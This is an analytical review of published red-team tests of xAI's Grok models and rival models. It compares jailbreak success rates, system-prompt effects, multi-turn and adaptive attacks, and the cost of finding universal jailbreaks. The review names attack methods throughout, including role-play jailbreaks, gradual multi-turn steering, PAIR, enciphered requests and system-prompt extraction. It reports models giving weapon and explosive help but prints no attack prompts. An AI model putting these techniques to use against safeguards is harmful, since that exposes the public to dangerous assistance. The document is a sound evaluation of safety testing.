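Holistic AI tested Grok 4 in July 2025 through the API, where the model had been available since its launch. Holistic AI's *Proactive AI Governance Could’ve Helped the Grok 4 Launch* describes three sets of 100 prompts. One set consisted of jailbreaks. The "standard" set contained harmful but straightforward requests, such as for misinformation, and the "harmful" set contained overtly malicious ones, such as for hate speech, violence or fraud. People scored every reply.

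| Set | Safe replies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 10% | 6% to 17% |
| Standard | 89% | 81% to 94% |
| Harmful | 85% | 77% to 91% |

SiliconANGLE's *Holistic AI report* (2025), based on an interview with the researchers, gives the total as 100 prompts across the three categories. Holistic AI's own page is more authoritative. If the total were 100, the intervals would be considerably wider, but the difference between jailbreaks and the other prompts would still be far too large to be due to chance.

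The four-point difference between the standard and overtly harmful sets is too small to be meaningful with samples of this size. The figures also don't show that Grok 4 resisted jailbreaks better than Grok 3. Grok 4's resistance rate was 10% and Grok 3's was 2.7%, but the confidence intervals overlap, and Holistic AI changed the prompts, the product and the scoring method between the two tests.

Grok 4 had learned to refuse some requests, since it replied safely to most of the plain ones, but the jailbreaks bypassed those refusals. The safe replies fit poorly with *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* and with the near-total failure that SplxAI, another security company, found that month when it tested Grok 4 without a system prompt. However, the three tests used different requests.

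Holistic AI draws conclusions that its test cannot support. It suggests that Grok 4's system prompts are too weak to prevent harm, but it does not mention sending a system prompt through the API, so the test provides little evidence about any system prompt. The company also presents the antisemitic posts of early July as Grok 4's, although Grok 3 wrote posts of that kind before Grok 4 came out. It recommends that customers buy the kind of monitoring it sells. These problems do not make the count of 90 successful jailbreaks wrong, but they make the commentary less trustworthy than the count.

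Holistic AI reported that the leading rival models did significantly better than Grok 4 on the same tests. In November, *The Chinese AI Surge* (Kerravala, 2025) reported results from a later round of Holistic AI's testing, which did not include Grok. Claude 4.5 and the Chinese model MiniMax M2 resisted every jailbreak, GPT-4.5 resisted 97%, and a DeepSeek model 87%. The lowest scores were 42% for Kimi K2 and 32% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Grok 4's 10% from July is lower than any of these scores, but the comparison is rough because Holistic AI used about 300 prompts per model both times without making clear whether they were the same ones. GPT-4.5's 97% also appears to be its old score of 36 out of 37.

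Another vendor's test had similar results. Promptfoo's *Grok 4 Security Report* (2025), also from July, covers 39 categories of attack and harmful request. Grok 4's average pass rate was 28.2%, and it passed none of the tests in a collection named after Pliny, the pseudonym of a prolific inventor of jailbreaks. Promptfoo doesn't say which product it used or whether it sent a system prompt. Its summary is also inconsistent, giving Grok 4 a pass rate for security and access control of 50% in one place and 77% in another. The zero on the Pliny collection is easier to interpret than these averages. The published percentages are consistent with about 45 attempts per category, and if the Pliny collection had that many, Grok 4's true pass rate on such prompts was probably below 8%.

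### Known attacks and new ones

A developer can add published jailbreak prompts to a model's training, or block them with a filter that recognises their wording. The model will then pass a test that uses the same prompts, but it may be no more resistant to new jailbreaks.

When Adversa AI's testers tried the famous adversarial jailbreak on ChatGPT in 2024, they got an error message instead of a refusal, which suggested that a filter had caught the prompt before the model answered. They suspected that OpenAI had blacklisted that one example and that others of its kind might still work. For the linguistic test, they had chosen a less popular relative of the best-known jailbreak in case developers had trained against the original. By February 2025, filters usually stopped the adversarial prompt before it reached the model, and Adversa AI replaced it with a newer one. Adversarial attacks then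 succeeded against three of the seven models in its table, compared with none in 2024. The models were different, so the new prompt may not account for all of the change, but a test with the old prompt would have missed these failures.

The same doubt applies to DeepSeek's scores. In Holistic AI's tests, its resistance was 32% in February 2025 and 87% in November, when the model tested appears to have been newer. The two scores don't show whether DeepSeek made its models harder to jailbreak in general or trained them on attacks that had worked before.

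When the jailbreak prompts are already known, a failure is more informative than a pass. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's perfect score could reflect broad resistance or good preparation for familiar prompts. Grok 3's score lacks this ambiguity, because the model complied with prompts that xAI could have found and tested before the release and that any user could copy without skill. The same holds for Grok 4 five months later, to the extent that Holistic AI's prompts were public. Holistic AI draws partly on a private library, which SiliconANGLE put at more than 300,000 prompts, and xAI could not have trained against those directly.

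A week after its own test, Adversa AI cited Holistic AI's 2.7% result in *Towards Secure AI Week 7* (2025) as further evidence against Grok 3. The tests were separate, but both relied on jailbreaks that give the model a character to play. A single weakness to that kind of prompt could account for much of both results, so their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to.

Collections of plain requests have a similar limitation. Even without a jailbreak, Grok 4 could look nearly as safe as the best models or much less safe, depending on which published requests a tester picked. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) listed results from a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests, with 1 as a perfect score. Grok 4 scored 0.92 on SimpleSafetyTests and 0.96 on a set of red-team prompts from Anthropic, close to its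 rivals. On HarmBench it scored 0.40, compared with 0.47 for DeepSeek R1, 0.65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.92 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.98 for GPT-5. HarmBench was designed for use with jailbreaks, but according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, the Stanford project sends the benchmark's 400 requests directly.

Testers can partly avoid the problem by keeping some prompts secret, or by rewording known ones and measuring how much the model's resistance drops. A large drop would suggest that the developer had trained the model to recognise particular texts. Neither Adversa AI nor Holistic AI reported such a comparison for Grok. Their attacks were also mostly single-turn, and Cisco found in 2026 that single-turn results do not predict how well a model resists attacks in a longer conversation.

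A newer approach is to estimate the cost of finding a jailbreak that works reliably. The research organisation FAR.AI did this for four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), using requests for help with chemical, biological and computer attacks. It found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for less than $300, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

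## Grok 4 through the API with and without a system prompt

Holistic AI did not report whether it gave Grok 4 a system prompt in its July 2025 test. SplxAI, another security company, sells automated red-teaming and a tool for strengthening system prompts. Its *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025), published on July 14, five days after the model's launch, measured how much difference a system prompt makes. CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok’s newest model is a huge mistake* noted that xAI announced Grok 4's availability to the US federal government the same day.

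### The experiment

SplxAI tested Grok 4 in three configurations, using more than 1,000 attack scenarios. In the first, the model received only the attacker's messages. In the second, it also received a basic system prompt for a finance chatbot, with the brief safety instructions that an average software company might write. In the third, it received a version of this prompt "hardened" by SplxAI's own tool. The tool finds the attacks that succeeded, rewrites the prompt to counter them, and retests until the model resists. SplxAI also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o for comparison, but only without a system prompt. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

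| Model and system prompt | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, none | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4, basic | 90.74 | 98.81 | 86.18 |
| Grok 4, hardened | 93.60 | 100.00 | 98.20 |
| GPT-4o, none | 33.78 | 18.04 | 0.00 |

Without a system prompt, Grok 4 obeyed hostile instructions in over 99% of prompt injection attempts. In the team's third test run, a jailbreak that had been online for more than a year got the model to produce profanity, violent instructions and a guide to making an explosive. The basic system prompt changed this almost completely, accounting for 97% of the total gain in security and 99% of the gain in safety. Developers can write such a prompt without buying anything from SplxAI.

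### What the scores measure

SplxAI's product manual defines the three categories, which the post leaves undefined. SplxAI's *Security* describes tests that try to jailbreak a chatbot, extract confidential material such as its system prompt, or turn it against its own users, for example by having it write phishing messages. SplxAI's *Safety* lists eight tests. Some concern serious crime, including weapons, drugs and malware, while others look for swearing, bias or fake news. SplxAI's *Business Alignment* covers a company's commercial rules, which require the chatbot to stay on topic, avoid sending customers to competitors, and not approve refunds or contracts without authority.

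The safety category includes both swearing and weapons, so a middling score would be hard to interpret. Grok 4's score of 0.42 is easier to interpret because it is so low. If the eight tests counted equally and each score were the percentage of attacks resisted, Grok 4 could have resisted at most 3.4% (8 × 0.42%) of the attacks in the test on illegal activities, so bad language alone cannot explain the result.

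SplxAI's *Model Benchmarks* explains that failures in high-risk tests carry a larger penalty and that these tests also count for more in the category score, so a security score of 0.30 does not mean that Grok 4 resisted three attacks in every thousand. The manual does not give the weights, and the July test may have used different ones. The post also omits the text of both system prompts, the number of attacks in each category, and the error rate of the automated judge. Customers can see the exact attacks on the company's platform, but readers of the post cannot.

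SplxAI reports that Grok 4 leaked restricted data when it had no system prompt. This is puzzling because a model without a system prompt has no confidential instructions to reveal, unless the testers put some in their own messages, and SplxAI does not mention doing this.

### Refusal on instruction

The three configurations used the same model with the same training, so Grok 4 must have been able to recognise and resist most of these attacks. It did so mainly when a system prompt instructed it to, and a developer could leave those instructions out.

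xAI's own account agrees. The Grok 4 card reports far fewer harmful answers with the refusal policy in the system prompt, and xAI adds that the model then reasons explicitly about the policy before it answers. The company attributes the effect to Grok 4's strong reasoning and its ability to follow instructions. It does not publish the rate of harmful answers without the policy, so the card confirms the direction of SplxAI's finding but not its size.

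Close instruction-following could explain both the worst and the best results in the table. A model that follows instructions closely will do what a hostile user asks unless a system prompt, which outranks the user, forbids it. This would also explain why a short system prompt was enough to improve such poor results.

The basic prompt may also have helped by giving the model a narrow role. A finance chatbot told to discuss only banking should refuse a question about explosives because it is off topic. Some of the improvement in safety may come from this restriction, which would not help a developer building a general assistant. SplxAI could have separated the two effects by testing one prompt that set a role without mentioning safety and another that gave safety rules without setting a role. xAI's finding suggests that rules about harm work by themselves, since its refusal policy does not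 confine the model to one subject.

### Who sends no system prompt

SplxAI associates the configuration that lacks a system prompt with hobbyists' scripts and misconfigured developer keys. A hobbyist trying out the model may send only a question, while a programming error may keep a company's carefully written system prompt from reaching the model. The company's product would still answer ordinary customers sensibly, so the loss of protection might go unnoticed.

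The post leaves out people who misuse the model on purpose. Anyone with an API account can write the system prompt, and a person who wants help with a weapon has no reason to include an instruction to refuse and could even tell the model to comply. The high scores in the table show how well a business can protect its chatbot from its customers, but they are irrelevant to deliberate misuse by someone who controls the system prompt.

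Protection against such a developer has to come from something xAI controls, such as the model's training, an input filter, or text that the developer cannot remove. xAI later adopted the third option, called the safety prefix, for models such as Grok 4 Fast.

### Weaknesses in the design

GPT-4o was more than a year old in July 2025, and SplxAI also described Grok 4 as a challenger to newer models from Anthropic and Google. The testers did not give GPT-4o either system prompt, so the experiment also cannot show whether Grok 4 depended on instructions more than other models did.

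The company's later tests partly fill these gaps. Three days after the Grok post, SplxAI's *We Broke Kimi K2, the New Open Model, in Minutes* (2025) reported results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. By August the company was calling itself SPLX. Its *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) covered GPT-5 and, again, GPT-4o, and its *GLM-4.5. Can It Pass the Enterprise AI Security Test* (2025) covered a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The company then tested two more models in *Can Claude Opus 4.1 Be Secured for Enterprise Use?* (2025) and *Deepseek-V3.1 AI Red Teaming* (2025).

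| Model | Published in 2025 | Security: none / basic prompt | Safety: none / basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 14 | 0.30 / 90.74 | 0.42 / 98.81 |
| Kimi K2 | July 17 | 1.55 / 44.56 | 4.47 / 65.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | July 17 | 34.63 / 67.98 | 39.72 / 99.20 |
| GPT-5 | August 8 | 2.26 / 43.27 | 13.57 / 57.15 |
| GPT-4o | August 8 | 81.95 / 52.37 | 20.06 / 94.54 |
| GLM-4.5 | August 11 | 1.64 / 54.11 | 5.37 / 98.94 |
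| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 25 | 78.61 / 53.27 | 26.63 / 99.30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 22 | 50.42 / 41.07 | 12.26 / 90.35 |

Grok 4 has the lowest scores without a system prompt, and its security score with the basic prompt is the highest by more than 20 points. This is consistent with Grok 4 being unusually obedient. Claude Sonnet 4 is the most useful comparison because it was a current rival and its results appeared in the same week. It did far better than Grok 4 on both measures without a system prompt.

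Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and GPT-5 also did badly without a system prompt, each scoring below 3 on security. GPT-5's result is especially surprising because it refused nearly all of HarmBench's direct requests in the Stanford project's tests, where Grok 4 did much worse. A model with a very low SPLX security score may therefore still refuse plain requests for dangerous help. A newer OpenAI model would not necessarily have outperformed GPT-4o in the comparison with Grok 4. In an earlier SplxAI test that CyberScoop reported, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse.

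Comparing scores from different dates is risky. GPT-4o's security score without a system prompt rose from 33.78 to 81.95 in less than four weeks, while its safety score barely changed. SPLX does not explain the increase, which could reflect a change in the attacks, the scoring or the model. Grok 4 might also have scored differently on security in August.

The configurations may not have faced the same attacks. Claude Opus 4.1's security score fell by 25 points when it received the basic prompt, and SPLX explained that some attacks, such as attempts to extract the system prompt, are possible only when there is one. If the July experiment worked the same way, Grok 4's security scores of 0.30 and 90.74 came from different sets of attacks. The difference is unlikely to have caused the improvement, since the additional attacks lowered Opus 4.1's score. The safety scores are probably easier to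 compare because SPLX's examples of attacks that need a system prompt come from the other two categories.

Grok 4's business score of zero without a system prompt means very little, because a model cannot identify competitors or off-topic subjects without information about the business it is serving. GPT-4o, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4 also scored zero.

The hardened prompt's results deserve the most caution because they advertise SplxAI's own product. According to the post, the tool keeps revising the prompt until the model resists the original attacks. The safety score of 100 on those attacks may therefore not carry over to new ones, and SplxAI does not report a test with new ones. The security gain over the basic prompt was only 2.9 points. The margin of error for that difference would be about 4 points if each category had a third of 1,000 attacks and the scores were simple percentages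 from separate samples. The larger gain was in business alignment, which matters more to the chatbot's owner than to public safety.

The company's commercial interest gives less reason to doubt the difference between the results with no system prompt and those with the basic one. The company had a reason to make the unprotected model look bad, but claiming that a short, ordinary prompt fixes most of the problem does little to help it sell an expensive one.

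### Three disagreeing tests from July 2025

Grok 4's safety score of 0.42 seems incompatible with Holistic AI's finding that 85% to 89% of the model's replies to direct requests were safe. The anonymous tester Eleventh Hour published seven requests and reported that the model complied with all of them.

| | SplxAI | Holistic AI | Eleventh Hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published July 14 | Published in mid-July | Tested July 10 and 11 |
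| Product | Bare model, so presumably the API | API | Almost certainly the consumer app |
| System prompt | None | Not stated | xAI's own |
| Requests | AI-written attacks, some disguised | 200 direct requests, on subjects such as misinformation, hate speech and fraud | Seven, on weapons, drugs, extremism and suicide |
| Judge | Software, with weighted scores | People | The tester |

Differences in the requests probably explain most of the disagreement. In SplxAI's system, a language model writes each attack according to a chosen strategy, and the software may then encode the text, translate it or run its words together. Because these are not plain requests, SplxAI's scores are better compared with Holistic AI's results on jailbreaks, to which Grok 4 replied safely 10% of the time. That is still above SplxAI's scores, but the gap is much smaller.

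SplxAI claims that a "simple, single-sentence user message" could get forbidden output from Grok 4. This would contradict Holistic AI's findings if it were true of plain requests in general, but SplxAI's only example is a known jailbreak.

Eleventh Hour's requests, some of which used an educational excuse or veiled wording, fall between the two kinds. If Grok 4 answered only 15% of such requests, as in Holistic AI's overtly malicious set, its chance of answering all seven would be 0.15⁷, or about one in 600,000. Luck is not a plausible explanation for a fixed list of seven, but Eleventh Hour chose the examples in *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*.

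The tests also covered different subjects. Grok 4 may have refused hate speech more readily than chemistry questions, for example. Promptfoo's July test, which also covered direct categories of harm, found pass rates of 11% for child exploitation, 13% for non-violent crime and 42% for self-harm. This spread suggests that the subject matters, but all three rates are far below Holistic AI's, so subject alone does not explain the conflicting results.

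Differences in grading can explain only part of the gap between the two companies' results. Holistic AI counted a reply as safe if the model refused or answered appropriately, so a balanced answer to a request for biased material could pass. SplxAI's weighting could lower its scores. But to produce this gap from the same replies, the two companies would have had to disagree on more than eight in ten of them.

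Holistic AI probably sent no system prompt or a weak one, since 90% of its jailbreaks worked. Judging by SplxAI's results, a protective prompt would explain the safe replies to direct requests, but it should also have stopped many of the jailbreaks. Eleventh Hour's results show that having a system prompt is not enough, since the app supplied xAI's own. The prompt has to specify what the model should refuse, and it is unclear whether xAI's did so at the time.

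The test dates matter less. According to an update to Eleventh Hour's post, xAI had by July 15 added simple filters that appeared to cover chemical, biological and self-harm requests. Holistic AI may have tested after that, but most of the subjects it names are outside those categories. xAI also changed Grok 4's consumer prompts around then, but the changes Willison (2025) describes dealt with how the model searched for its own name and opinions.

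The explanation that best fits all three tests is that Grok 4 refused most blunt requests without being told to, but complied when a request was slightly disguised or came with a weak excuse. If so, "refused almost nothing" fairly describes how the model handled SplxAI's attacks without a system prompt, but is an exaggeration if applied to every harmful request. The published material isn't enough to confirm this, because neither company released its full set of prompts and Eleventh Hour did not say whether Grok 4 had refused anything.

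A decisive test would send the same requests in plain and disguised form, with and without a system prompt, on the same day, and grade every response by the same rule. In its own test of Grok 4, xAI came close to this but published results only for the model with its safeguards in place.

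## Attacks over several messages and the comparison with rival models

After a chatbot refuses a forbidden request, the user can reword it, divide it into harmless-looking parts, or lead up to it slowly over a long conversation. Adversa AI and Holistic AI mostly attacked Grok with single messages, so their results provide little evidence about how it responds to a persistent user.

Within two days of Grok 4's release in July 2025, NeuralTrust got the model to give forbidden instructions by steering the conversation gradually over several messages. The company sells protection against such attacks. In *Grok-4 Jailbreak*, Pignati (2025) reports success rates of 67% for an incendiary weapon, 50% for an illegal drug and 30% for toxins, all through the API without a system prompt. Neither Pignati nor SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release* gives the number of attempts.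 The 67% rate could come from as few as three attempts, and the 30% rate from as few as ten.

### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

Cisco, a networking company that also sells security products, published a much larger comparison on May 27, 2026, covering 15 closed models (those available only as a service) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The researchers sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total, about 466 per model. The multi-turn attacks used several broad strategies, such as giving the model a role to play or reframing a request it had refused.

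xAI's entry was Grok 4.1 Fast. Cisco ran it once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off, and counted the two settings as two of the 15 models. The company tested base models, without the system prompt, filters or other controls that a finished product would have. An outside tester cannot remove what a developer adds to its own API, however, so if xAI was attaching its safety prefix to this model, the prefix was still there.

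| Model | Single-turn attack success rate | Multi-turn attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Five Claude models | 2.19% to 3.64% | 11.16% to 16.20% |
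| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The other two models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, had multi-turn rates of 12.18% and 12.61%. Grok 4.1 Fast therefore had the worst multi-turn result without reasoning and the third worst with reasoning. In early 2025, Grok 3 also did worse than OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet against known jailbreaks.

xAI could object that Cisco compared a cheap, quick Grok with its rivals' best models. By the time the report came out, xAI had also released Grok 4.20. But the comparison includes cheap, quick models from other companies too, and they did well. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a multi-turn rate of 13.53%, and GPT-5.4 Nano did better than the full GPT-5.4. A small model can evidently resist this kind of attack.

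Cisco's main conclusion is that single-turn results poorly predict multi-turn results. In the clearest example, Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite both failed about 34% of the time in the single-turn test, but Grok came last in the multi-turn test and Nova came first.

The change from one column to the other is harder to interpret. All three Nova models did better against multi-turn attacks than against single messages. This is odd, because an attacker who can continue after a refusal should do at least as well as one who has to stop, provided both make the same requests and start the same way. The two tests probably used different requests, as well as allowing different numbers of messages. Comparing models within a column is therefore safer than attributing Grok's rise from 34% to 88% to the extra messages alone.

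### Why reasoning might help

With reasoning on, Grok 4.1 Fast's attack success rate in the multi-turn test was about half what it was with reasoning off, while the single-turn rate fell by less than a third. The contrast is sharper in odds, the number of successful attacks per failed one, which fell from about 7.5 to 0.8 in the multi-turn test but only from 0.52 to 0.32 in the single-turn test.

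Cisco offers no explanation and describes the result as an association. What follows is conjecture.

In a gradual attack, each message asks for only slightly more than the one before. A model that replies at once may continue the pattern, whereas a model that first works out what the user wants has a chance to notice where the conversation has been going. This would explain why reasoning made the most difference in the multi-turn test. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, argue more generally that deliberation gives a model more room to notice adversarial framing and gives the developer's monitoring software a text to check before the answer goes out. They did not run any Grok model with its reasoning off, so their tests do not measure the effect.

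A second possibility is that the model needs the reasoning step to apply its rules. xAI reported that Grok 4 reasoned explicitly about the refusal policy before answering when the policy was in its system prompt. If Grok 4.1 Fast received similar text through the safety prefix, it would have had the rules in both its reasoning and non-reasoning modes but would have reasoned about them only in the former.

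The difference may also come from training. xAI trained Grok 4.20 on worked examples of reasoning about the refusal policy. If it also trained Grok 4.1 Fast this way, the model would have learned to refuse mainly after reasoning, and might refuse less readily without it. Repeating Cisco's attacks in both modes, with and without a refusal policy in the system prompt, would help distinguish these explanations. If reasoning helps mostly by letting the model apply written rules, adding the rules should widen the gap between the modes.

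Reasoning does not always make a model safer. The models that Yong and Bach studied generated excuses for harmful requests in their reasoning. Whether reasoning improves safety may depend largely on what the developer has trained the model to reason about.

Reasoning takes time and costs money, so a developer building a fast, cheap product on Grok 4.1 Fast has a good reason to turn it off, and the product's users usually cannot tell. Cisco therefore wants AI companies to publish how such settings affect safety as well as performance. Even with reasoning on, Grok does worse than most of its rivals. Its rate of 43.47% is still 19 percentage points above GPT-5.4's and more than two and a half times that of the worst Claude model.

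### What the 88% includes

Cisco picked its prompts partly because they had high success rates, and made those on violence and self-harm deliberately difficult. This raises the rates for every model, so Cisco's percentages don't estimate how often Grok's safeguards fail in ordinary use. The choice of prompts could also affect the ranking, if they had succeeded more often against some companies' models than others'.

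The percentages also combine subjects of very different seriousness. In the single-turn test, the attacks succeeded most often on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The multi-turn test covers murder, but also branded content and the exploitation of forests. xAI may have meant to allow some of the swearing that Cisco counts as a failure.

Most categories have only about five multi-turn attacks per model, which is too few to calculate a rate for Grok on weapons alone. But Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning failed so often overall that its total implies a minimum failure rate on attacks seeking seriously dangerous help. It resisted 11.7% of all attacks. If half of all attacks were serious, and every attack it resisted was among them, it would have resisted 23.4% of the serious attacks and failed on the other 76.6%. If only a quarter were serious, it would still have failed on at least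 53% of them. With reasoning on, the model resisted more than half of all attacks, so the same calculation gives no minimum. The 43.47% of attacks that succeeded could in principle all have been on less serious subjects, although that is unlikely.

The Next Web reported the range of 8% to 88% under a headline about questions on biological weapons, but the 88% is Grok's rate across all subjects in the 15-model comparison, and most of those subjects are unrelated to biology. The article also says, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Cisco researchers steered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini into giving information on biological weapons within five turns.

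Cisco took the success and failure labels from an existing dataset and did not recheck them. Labeling errors are unlikely to explain Grok's score. If the graders had wrongly marked refusals as successes equally often for every model, that error rate could hardly be above 7.89%, which is Nova 2 Lite's total success rate. Correcting for errors at that rate would lower Grok's 88.30% by only about one point. Errors specific to Grok could inflate its score more, for example if graders mistook its cheeky tone for compliance.

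The margins of error are wider than Cisco's method suggests, because its formula treats every attack as independent. With 466 attacks, it gives Grok 4.1 Fast a margin of 2.9 points either way without reasoning and 4.5 points with it. But the attacks came from about 97 conversations per model, with an average of 4.8 attacks in each, and attacks within one conversation are likely to succeed or fail together. To allow for this, the margin should be multiplied by

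√(1 + (m − 1)r),

where m is the number of attacks per conversation and r is the correlation between their outcomes. If r is 0.5, the margins grow by a factor of 1.7. In the worst case r is 1, each conversation carries only as much information as a single attack, and the factor is 2.2. Grok's margins would then be 6.4 and 9.9 points.

Even in the worst case, the 45-point difference between the two modes has a margin of only about 12 points, so chance does not explain it. Grok with reasoning also remains clearly worse than GPT-5.4. Two smaller gaps could be due to chance because they fall within the worst-case margin. Grok with reasoning is 13 points worse than Nova Micro, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are 8 points apart.

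### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Grok did better in a comparison from August 2026. *aiXamine* (2026), a research paper on the safety, security and privacy of language models, measured resistance to three kinds of jailbreak. Two were fixed sets, one of general jailbreak techniques and one of coded or enciphered requests. The third was PAIR, an automated attack in which a second model keeps revising its prompt based on the target's answers. Scores are out of 100, with higher scores meaning more resistance, and the overall score is the plain average of the three.

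| Model | General jailbreaks | Enciphered requests | Adaptive attack | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 99.52 | 99.88 | 96 | 98.46 |
| GPT-5 | 98.82 | 96.80 | 75 | 90.21 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.10 | 97.12 | 38 | 78.07 |
| Grok 4 | 96.77 | 99.72 | 23 | 73.17 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.90 | 96.15 | 20 | 70.35 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 83.13 | 61.13 | 11.11 | 51.79 |
| Grok 3 | 68.41 | 73.67 | 0 | 47.36 |

Against the fixed sets, Grok 4.1 was about as good as Claude 4.5 and slightly ahead of GPT-5. It also did better than Gemini 3 on all three measures. Each new Grok in the table scores higher overall than the one before. Judged by the first two columns alone, Grok 4.1 would be among the best-protected models available.

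The adaptive attack separates the models much more clearly. It got past Grok 4.1 62% of the time, GPT-5 25% and Claude 4.5 4%. Nearly all the adaptive scores are whole numbers, which would fit 100 attempts per model. If so, the 15-point improvement from Grok 4 to Grok 4.1 has a margin of error of just under 13 points and is probably real. Grok 4's three-point lead over Gemini 3 could easily be chance. Because two of the three tests are fixed, the overall score overstates the robustness of any model that handles known attacks well and new ones badly.

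Grok 4's near-perfect scores on the fixed sets are surprising because Holistic AI found in July 2025 that it replied safely to only 10% of jailbreaks. Holistic AI may have used different jailbreaks, and xAI added protections after the launch. The low scores on adaptive attacks suggest that Grok had learned to recognise particular tricks more than to resist new ones.

PAIR differs from a multi-turn attack because it usually sends each revised prompt in a new conversation, so earlier messages cannot influence the target. In both tests, however, Grok did far worse than the Claude models once the attacker could respond to its refusals. Google's Gemini had the same weakness. Two open models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family resisted the adaptive attack 98% and 99% of the time, so such strong resistance is not limited to the American companies with the largest safety teams.

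### Effort as a yardstick

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has spent two years breaking the safeguards of leading models. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk dated December 1, that the institute had jailbroken every model it had tried. Its team looks for universal jailbreaks, which work repeatedly across the many requests a real harmful project would involve, so a single rude or alarming answer does not count.

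The time this took varied widely. The team needed about ten minutes to break one model's safeguards, using a public attack they already knew, but more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later. The time also depended on the subject. For one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

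Davies mentions work with OpenAI, Anthropic and most of the leading AI companies but does not name Grok, so it is unknown whether Grok was among the models or which of these times would apply to it.

If every model breaks eventually, knowing that a model can be broken does not help anyone choose between them. In spring 2026, for example, staff of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used AI platforms at the time. GAO published the results on November 18 in *Artificial Intelligence*. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), each platform produced feasible plans for an attack in under 12 hours. The test confirms that Grok can be led to help with such a plan, but it cannot show whether Grok's safeguards were easier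 to get past than Claude's, because GAO assigned each platform at random to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, and identified the platforms only as A to D.

The effort a jailbreak takes also matters more to public safety than whether one is possible. Many people who might misuse a chatbot have little skill or patience, and a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to defeat will stop most of them. A long attack also involves many suspicious messages, and each one gives the company another chance to notice the user and close the account.

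An attack success rate gives a rough measure of the effort an attack takes. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. Cisco's attacker would therefore need just over one attempt against Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, two or three with reasoning, nine against Claude Opus 4.5 and about 13 against Nova 2 Lite. The newest rival models appear to be even harder to attack. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record, puts the chance of getting help with chemical weapons in one attempt at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The lower figure would mean about 70 attempts on average, although Gray Swan's attacks differ from Cisco's. These averages are only a guide, because some requests may succeed at once and others may never succeed.

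Effort is also an imperfect measure. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric", and the time needed depends heavily on who is trying. The ten-minute result came from specialists who had a working attack ready. The effort may also be needed only once, since anyone can copy a universal jailbreak after its inventor posts it online. When testers give up without success, they learn only that an attack would take more effort than they spent.

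In the institute's experience, better safeguards have come mostly from deliberate investment rather than from models becoming more intelligent. Davies compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack in a public competition and found only a weak relationship, with differences in capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in resistance. xAI therefore cannot count on each more capable Grok to be safer without further work. The large effect of reasoning in Cisco's test is compatible with this finding, because that test compared two settings of one model, and what the developer has trained a model to do with its reasoning may matter more than how capable it is.

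### The price of breaking Grok 4.5

The nonprofit FAR.AI has published the best comparison of jailbreaking effort that includes a recent Grok. Of the four leading models compared, Grok 4.5 took the least effort to jailbreak. Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.5 through the API in the week of July 13, 2026, with reasoning at its highest setting. They used no protective system prompt, and some of their attacks supplied a hostile one.

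The researchers began with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from public sources. A computer generated 1,000 random combinations of these, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. Some combinations included a scripted follow-up message, but none adapted to the model's answers. The target requests covered chemical, biological, explosive, cyber, and radiological or nuclear attacks, with 72 requests in each of these five areas. The researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per area and dropped it from any area where it failed. To count as universal, a combination had to work on at least 75% of the 72 requests in an area.

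| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

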